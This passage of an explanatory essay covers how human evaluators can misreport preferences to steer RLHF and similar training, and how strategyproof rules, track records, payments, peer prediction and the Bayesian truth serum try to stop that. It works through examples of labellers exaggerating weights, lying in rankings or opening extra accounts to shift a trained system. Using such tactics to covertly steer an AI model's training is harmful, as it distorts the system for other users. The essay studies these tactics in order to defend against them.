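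Another comment on the post points out that "I value animals" is nearly worthless as evidence, and that "I value animals more than economic growth" would be more informative. Even a perfect detector can't find a trade-off in a statement that doesn't contain one. It would also accept everything Stevenson's munitions maker says about war, because he means it.

An imperfect detector would discard a lot of good evidence. Suppose 10% of Vera's verdicts are insincere, and the detector flags 75% of those but also 25% of the sincere ones. Of 1,000 verdicts, it flags 75 insincere and 225 sincere ones, so three-quarters of the flagged verdicts are sincere. Dropping them all would reduce the insincere share from 10% to about 4%, but would also remove a quarter of her sincere verdicts. The loss would be worse if the detector most often flagged honest people who are nervous or unsure, because the remaining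 verdicts would then overrepresent confident people. The method also needs a face or a voice, which most chatbot ratings don't include.

Nobody appears to have published a test of Armstrong's step from facts to values. A researcher could have people choose between two films in private, when nothing depended on the answer, and later ask them to recommend both. If a detector trained only on factual lies could tell which recommendation was false, the assumption would have some support, at least for tastes in films.

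## Misreporting when many evaluators shape one system

Vera had a reason to exaggerate to Otto because her bakery gave her an interest that he didn't share. When many people's verdicts shape one system, an evaluator can have a reason to exaggerate even without an outside interest like the bakery, because each person can gain by pulling the result away from what the others want.

Suppose a taxi company uses one setting for all its self-driving cars. At 0 the cars always take the fastest road, and at 10 they always take the quietest. Five passengers want settings of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and Vera is the one who wants 6. If the company takes the mean of honest answers, the setting is 4. If Vera reports 10 instead of 6, the mean rises to 4.8, which is closer to what she wants. If the company takes the median, the setting is 4 whether she reports 6 or 10, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. A rule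 is *strategyproof* if no evaluator can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example in which three evaluators rate a single chatbot response. One thinks it deserves a 3 and expects the other two to give it a 6. Honest ratings average 5, but the first evaluator can pull the average down to 4 by giving a 0. The median is 6 either way. They add that the median is strategyproof only if each evaluator's sole aim is to bring the result closer to their own honest rating.

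*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a strategyproof method as one that in effect gives each person their favourite result from a menu that depends only on what the others reported. This explains the difference between the median and the mean. With the others at 2, 3, 4 and 5, Vera can move the median anywhere from 3 to 4, and she gets her favourite in that range, 4, by being honest. She can move the mean anywhere from 2.8 to 4.8, but she has to lie to get her favourite, 4.8.

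The other passengers can exaggerate too. If all five keep adjusting their answers until nobody can gain by changing, the three who want 2, 3 and 4 report 0, and the two who want 5 and 6 report 10. The mean is 4, as it was with honest answers, so the company does no worse. But a learner that used the answers to infer what each passenger wants would be wrong about all five. Exaggeration can also change the mean. If every passenger wanted a setting 3 points higher, the mean would be 7 with honest answers and 6 with exaggerated ones.

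### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The median works here because each passenger has a favourite setting and likes the others less the further they are from it. Many choices don't have this structure. For example, three roads that differ in speed, noise and danger may have no natural order.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved, in 1973 and 1975, that voting rules that pick a winner from everyone's ranking of the options cannot, in general, remove the incentive to misreport. If at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking, either the rule always picks one particular person's favourite or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting.

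The theorem doesn't apply if any of its conditions fails. With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use chance or charge money. And it shows only that misreporting can sometimes benefit a voter, not that it often does or that voters will know when. Conitzer and colleagues note that people may have less incentive to manipulate a vote if they don't know the others' preferences or the rule, but they compare relying on this to relying on obscurity for computer security.

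RLHF is open to this kind of manipulation. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that RLHF on comparisons picks the option with the highest *Borda count* if the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model is removed. An option gets one point each time an evaluator prefers it to another. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes that designers can adopt this voting rule without intending to.

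Suppose three passengers rank the detour first, the ring road second and the school road last. Two others rank the ring road first, the detour second and the school road last. The detour wins with 8 points to the ring road's 7. If the two who prefer the ring road falsely rank the detour last, it falls to 6 points and the ring road wins with 7. If only one of them did this, the two routes would tie. A learner that treated their reports as sincere would wrongly conclude that two passengers prefer driving past the school to taking the detour.

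Thumbs-up and thumbs-down have the same problem. Suppose the company picks the road with the most approvals, and the detour and the ring road have three each. Vera approves of both but likes the ring road better. If she honestly gives both a thumbs-up, they tie at four, but if she gives the detour a thumbs-down, the ring road wins. Gibbard's 1973 result covers any kind of ballot, so no fixed way of counting thumbs can avoid this problem entirely when three or more roads can win, unless one passenger always decides.

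### How much damage one labeller can do

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study people who compare a system's outputs in order to train it. In their model there are k of these *labellers*, and each compares n pairs of outputs. A labeller's utility for an output is

θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …,

where the φ's are the output's scores on known features, such as speed and quiet, and the θ's are the weights the labeller gives them. Labellers choose between outputs according to the Bradley–Terry model, so they pick the better one more reliably when the difference is large. A strategic labeller answers as if their weights were different. The designer wants to maximise *social welfare*, the average of the labellers' true utilities.

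In one of their examples, restated here with roads, Vera cares only about speed and another passenger only about quiet. Route A scores 0.5 on each. Route B scores 0.75 on speed and 0 on quiet. With honest answers, A's total is 1 and B's is 0.75, so the system picks A. If Vera pretends to dislike quiet as much as she likes speed, A's total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so the system picks B. Her utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other passenger's falls from 0.5 to 0.

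A single labeller can do much more harm than this. The proof uses a feature that nobody cares about, such as street lamps. Suppose four passengers give a weight of 1 to smoothness, and Vera gives a weight of 1 to a view of the river.

| | Smoothness | River view | Street lamps | Honest total | Total if Vera claims a weight of 4 on lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
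| Route B | 0 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 40.4 |

Vera's false claim makes the system choose route B. She gains 0.1, and the other four lose 10 each. Exaggerating her love of the river wouldn't have worked, because route B has hardly any view. She can make her claim about lamps convincing by choosing the better-lit route almost every time, since the learner infers a strong preference from consistent answers.

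The example works only if Vera can claim a weight four times as large as anyone else's. In the general proof, her claimed weight is k − 1 times the others' true weights. If the company limited every passenger's weight to 1, route B's total would be at most 10.1 and her misreport would fail. Such a limit would also undercount the preferences of people who really do care four times as much.

### The cost of removing the incentive

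Kleine Buening and colleagues treat the training problem as an election and prove that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of labellers. With five labellers, that limit is one-fifth.

1. Treat each output as a candidate. Give every labeller a utility of 1 for their favourite, slightly less than 1 for their second choice, and almost 0 for the rest.
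2. A strategyproof training method now works as a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, it must either follow one labeller or never pick more than two of the candidates.
3. If it follows one labeller, suppose that labeller's favourite is everyone else's last choice, and their second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method produces a total utility of about 1, when it could have produced nearly k.
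4. If only two candidates can win, suppose nobody cares for either. The method then produces almost nothing.

The bound also holds for randomized methods, and more data doesn't improve it. But it describes the worst case, in which the one labeller who decides disagrees completely with the rest about what is best. If all five passengers want the same road, following any of them gives the best result.

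To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and estimate each labeller's weights separately, with a margin of error. Their method then takes the median weight for each feature and picks the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights within the margins. Vera's trick with the street lamps fails here because the other four labellers give lamps a weight of zero, so the median is zero.

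The main assumption is that the system can raise or lower its score on any feature without affecting the others. Each feature then becomes a separate question of whether the system should have more or less of it, and a median settles that question much as a majority vote would. This assumption rarely holds for roads, since a quiet road may also be slow. The method also needs each labeller's comparisons to cover everything the system might do, not just the best behaviour, because a lie could lead the system to almost any behaviour.

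Under these assumptions, the most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features, so four times as many comparisons halve it. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the loss of welfare is at most

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

More labellers reduce the first term but increase the second, so each labeller must also make many more comparisons.

The first term depends on the proof's claim that the median weight approaches the mean as the number of labellers grows. This is true if people's weights are spread evenly around the mean, but not if they are lopsided. Suppose 60% of passengers give speed a weight of +1 and 40% give it −5. The mean is −1.4, so slower cars would be better overall. But the median stays at +1 with any number of passengers, so the system will choose faster cars. The paper includes no experiments to show how often this happens.

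Kleine Buening and colleagues work with comparisons, but some of their results also apply to single verdicts. The 1/k bound still holds, because the election in the proof works however labellers express their preferences. Evaluators also still have an incentive to exaggerate, since a logistic reward model treats consistent approval as a sign of strong preference. The median method's guarantee doesn't directly apply, because the learner has to guess the baseline behind a single verdict, and a strategic evaluator could pretend to have a stricter one. When evaluators give a single act a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the median is just the majority's verdict, so it doesn't reflect how much anyone cares.

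### Voting on one question at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues look for strategyproof methods in systems that answer many separate questions, each with two possible answers. If people vote on each question and the system counts only which side they take, they gain nothing by exaggerating. Honest voting is the best strategy on each question, and therefore on the whole set.

One such method is *random dictatorship*, which picks an evaluator at random for each question and gives the answer that person would choose. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reproduce the average effect of this lottery, exactly or as closely as the designer likes, by varying its answers, so the company doesn't have to draw lots.

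They also find that ordinary RLHF behaves much like this lottery if the questions in training resemble those in use. On average, the trained model has the same effect as picking a labeller at random for each question and copying that person's answer, including any inconsistency. Suppose Vera is one of five labellers and prefers the detour by 1 unit. By the logistic formula, she chooses it 73% of the time. If she answers as though she preferred it by 3 units, she chooses it 95% of the time, and the model takes the detour about 4 percentage points more often. She can always gain a little more by answering more consistently. But if everyone already chooses their preferred option every time, nobody can gain by exaggerating, so RLHF becomes strategyproof.

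Vera's strategy is hardly a lie, because she only chooses her preferred road more often. The street lamp manipulation is more serious, but it requires a system that estimates how strongly each person feels, adds up the estimates and always picks the option with the highest total. The two papers make different assumptions about what the system does with people's answers, so they don't contradict each other.

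Random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel, so it can favor an option that is worse overall. Suppose one passenger, who is ill, values the quiet road 10 more than the fast road, and nine others each value it 1 less. The quiet road is better by 1 in total, but a random dictator chooses the fast road nine times in ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in such cases random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare.

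Losses were smaller in four sets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which option was better but differed in how much they cared. In the chatbot data, with 2,387 annotators, some people ended up worse off than if the model had answered at random. This also happened under ordinary RLHF and the method that maximised total welfare. These tests measure the loss from strategyproofness when the recorded choices are honest, but they don't show whether anyone would have lied.

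### Limiting the gain from misreporting

Kim and colleagues allow some incentive to misreport but limit how much a group can gain from it. For each option, their method finds the rival that does best against it and records the share of evaluators who prefer the option to that rival. It then picks each option with a probability proportional to that share.

In the example with five passengers, three prefer the detour to the ring road, two prefer the ring road to the detour, and nobody prefers the school road to the ring road. The method takes the detour 60% of the time, the ring road 40%, and the school road never. If the two passengers who prefer the ring road pretend to like the school road better than the detour, none of these numbers changes. The same lie would have made the ring road win under the Borda count.

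A group can't raise its favourite's score by lying, because its members already prefer that option to everything else. It can only lower rivals' scores. Kim and colleagues prove that if a group makes up a share w of the evaluators, its favourite can't have a probability above (w + 1)/2. For a group of 20%, this limit is 60%, which is a weak guarantee, though the limit in a particular case is often lower.

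A simulation of manipulation used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. By misreporting, a group raised the probability of its favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF. The gain was 1.2 points under Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of options that no other mix beats in direct comparisons, and about 0.09 points under one version of the new method. The new method's basic version reflects the evaluators' first choices most closely, but people preferred its picks to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF.

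### Track records and payments

A company can also give more weight to evaluators who have been right before. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) describes a navigation service that asks its users which of two statements about traffic is correct. All users start with the same weight. Later the service checks their answers against official data, such as readings from the nearly 40,000 sensors in California's roads, and adjusts each user's weight according to their accuracy.

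Hao and Duan prove that users then do best by answering honestly, and that the total loss compared with following the most accurate user grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. If the total loss were 10 after 100 rounds, it would be about 100 after 10,000, so the loss per round would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. With a median, the loss per round doesn't fall toward zero even when everyone is honest, because a median never gives the most accurate user full credit.

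This works for questions such as whether a road is congested, but no sensor can check whether Vera likes the detour. If the company measured her accuracy by how often she agreed with other passengers, it would penalise her for having unusual tastes. It would also give some people more votes than others. Conitzer and colleagues think this may sometimes be justified in training AI, for example when some evaluators have more experience, but it departs from the usual democratic standard.

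Another approach is to charge people for the effect of their reports. In a *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*, everyone states how much each option is worth to them, the system picks the option with the highest total, and each person pays for any loss their report causes the others. Suppose the slow road is worth £2 more than the fast one to Vera, and the fast road is worth £3 more to the other passengers combined. If she reports honestly, the fast road wins and she pays nothing. If she claims £4, the slow road wins, but she pays £3 for something worth £2 to her. The people in Whitfill and Slocum's study only said what they would pay for a better answer. Charging them this way would have given them a reason to report it accurately.

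The mechanism assumes that people don't collude and that utility can be measured in money, which gives rich people more influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that research on annotators' incentives typically assumes a pool of contracted professionals. Ordinary users get nothing for a thumbs-up, and few would press the button if it could cost them money.

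### Rewarding honesty when nobody can check it

Drazen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum* in 2004, and Miller and colleagues proposed *peer prediction* in 2005. Both methods use other people's answers to reward honesty.

Paying people for agreement, the obvious way to use other people's answers, can encourage lying. Suppose 90% of drives are good. After a good drive, 80% of passengers feel that it was good, and after a bad one, 20% do. If Vera feels that a drive was bad, there is still a 62% chance that another passenger on the same drive felt it was good. If the company pays her £1 for agreeing with that passenger, she is more likely to earn it by saying "good".

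Peer prediction pays her for how well her verdict predicts the other passenger's. If Vera felt the drive was good, the chance that the other passenger did too is 78%. The company therefore treats her "good" as a prediction of 78% and her "bad" as a prediction of 62%, and pays her

1 − (result − prediction)²

pounds. The result is 1 if the other passenger says "good" and 0 otherwise. The table shows what she can expect if that passenger is honest.

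| What Vera felt | Expected payment for "good" | Expected payment for "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| The drive was good | £0.83 | £0.80 |
| The drive was bad | £0.73 | £0.76 |

Honesty pays best in both rows, though only by about 3p. The company also needs to know all the probabilities in the example in advance. If all the passengers agree to say "good" every time, each earns £0.95, more than any of them can expect from being honest.

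The Bayesian truth serum doesn't require the company to know the probabilities. It asks each person for a verdict and for a prediction of how many others will approve. A verdict then earns

log(actual share who gave it / average predicted share),

using a geometric average. A verdict earns a positive score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. People also earn points for accurate predictions, which gives them a reason to predict honestly.

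The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose passengers initially believe it is equally likely that 80% or 40% of them like the slow road. Someone who likes it thinks 80% is twice as likely as 40%, and predicts that 67% will approve. Someone who dislikes it thinks 40% is three times as likely as 80%, and predicts that 50% will approve. With many honest passengers, the scores are as follows.

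| Verdict | If 80% like the road | If 40% like the road | Expected by someone who likes it | Expected by someone who dislikes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | +0.24 | −0.34 | +0.05 | −0.19 |
| "Bad" | −0.59 | +0.34 | −0.28 | +0.11 |

Each person expects a higher score for answering honestly, because they expect their own opinion to be more common than the group predicts.

This result also assumes that there are many evaluators and that they start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed. People who hold the same opinion must draw the same conclusion from it, and everyone must expect the others to be honest. If Vera knows that her taste is unusual, she can't infer anything about other passengers from her liking for the slow road, and she may no longer get the best score by being honest.

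Both methods also assume that people care only about the payment. If each point is worth £1, Vera loses about 33p on average by saying "bad" about a road she likes. She would still do it if getting the company to choose the ring road were worth more to her than that. A small payment might be enough to keep evaluators honest in a group of thousands, where one verdict rarely changes the result, but it might not be enough in a group of five.

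### Do real evaluators misreport strategically?

There is good evidence that people game systems when they have something to gain. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) cites research on Uber drivers who coordinated when they logged on and off to affect the app's prices. Hao and Duan cite findings that many Amazon Mechanical Turk workers lied in screening questions, for example about their experience or the devices they owned, to get better-paid tasks. They also cite weather forecasters who overstated the chance of rain, and interpret this as an attempt to gain influence.

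There is very little direct evidence that annotators or chatbot users misreport their judgments of an AI system's output to steer its training. In the cases above, the Uber drivers weren't evaluating anything, and the Mechanical Turk workers lied about themselves to get work. Research on strategyproof training mostly assumes that labellers are strategic and works out what they would do. Kleine Buening and colleagues say only that labellers might misreport to favour their own views.

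Strategic misreporting could go unnoticed even if it were common, because a strategic verdict looks like an ordinary difference of taste. A researcher could look for it by telling a random half of annotators that their ratings will shape a model they use themselves, and the other half that the ratings are only for a survey. More extreme ratings in the first group would suggest exaggeration, although they could also mean that those annotators took more care.

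For now, there is better evidence that annotators give answers that don't reflect any settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found systematic inconsistency in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A strategyproof rule wouldn't fix this, because it only removes a reason to hide an opinion, and these annotators may not have had an opinion to hide.

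The motive to misreport also varies. An annotator paid by the task may never use the finished model and has little reason to steer it, while an organised group with a political cause has more reason to. When a public ranking of AI models depends on visitors' votes, companies and their supporters have an obvious reason to coordinate their voting. A median gives little protection against people who can vote more than once. If Vera opens two extra accounts and reports 10 from each, the seven answers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10 and 10, and the median rises from 4 to 5.
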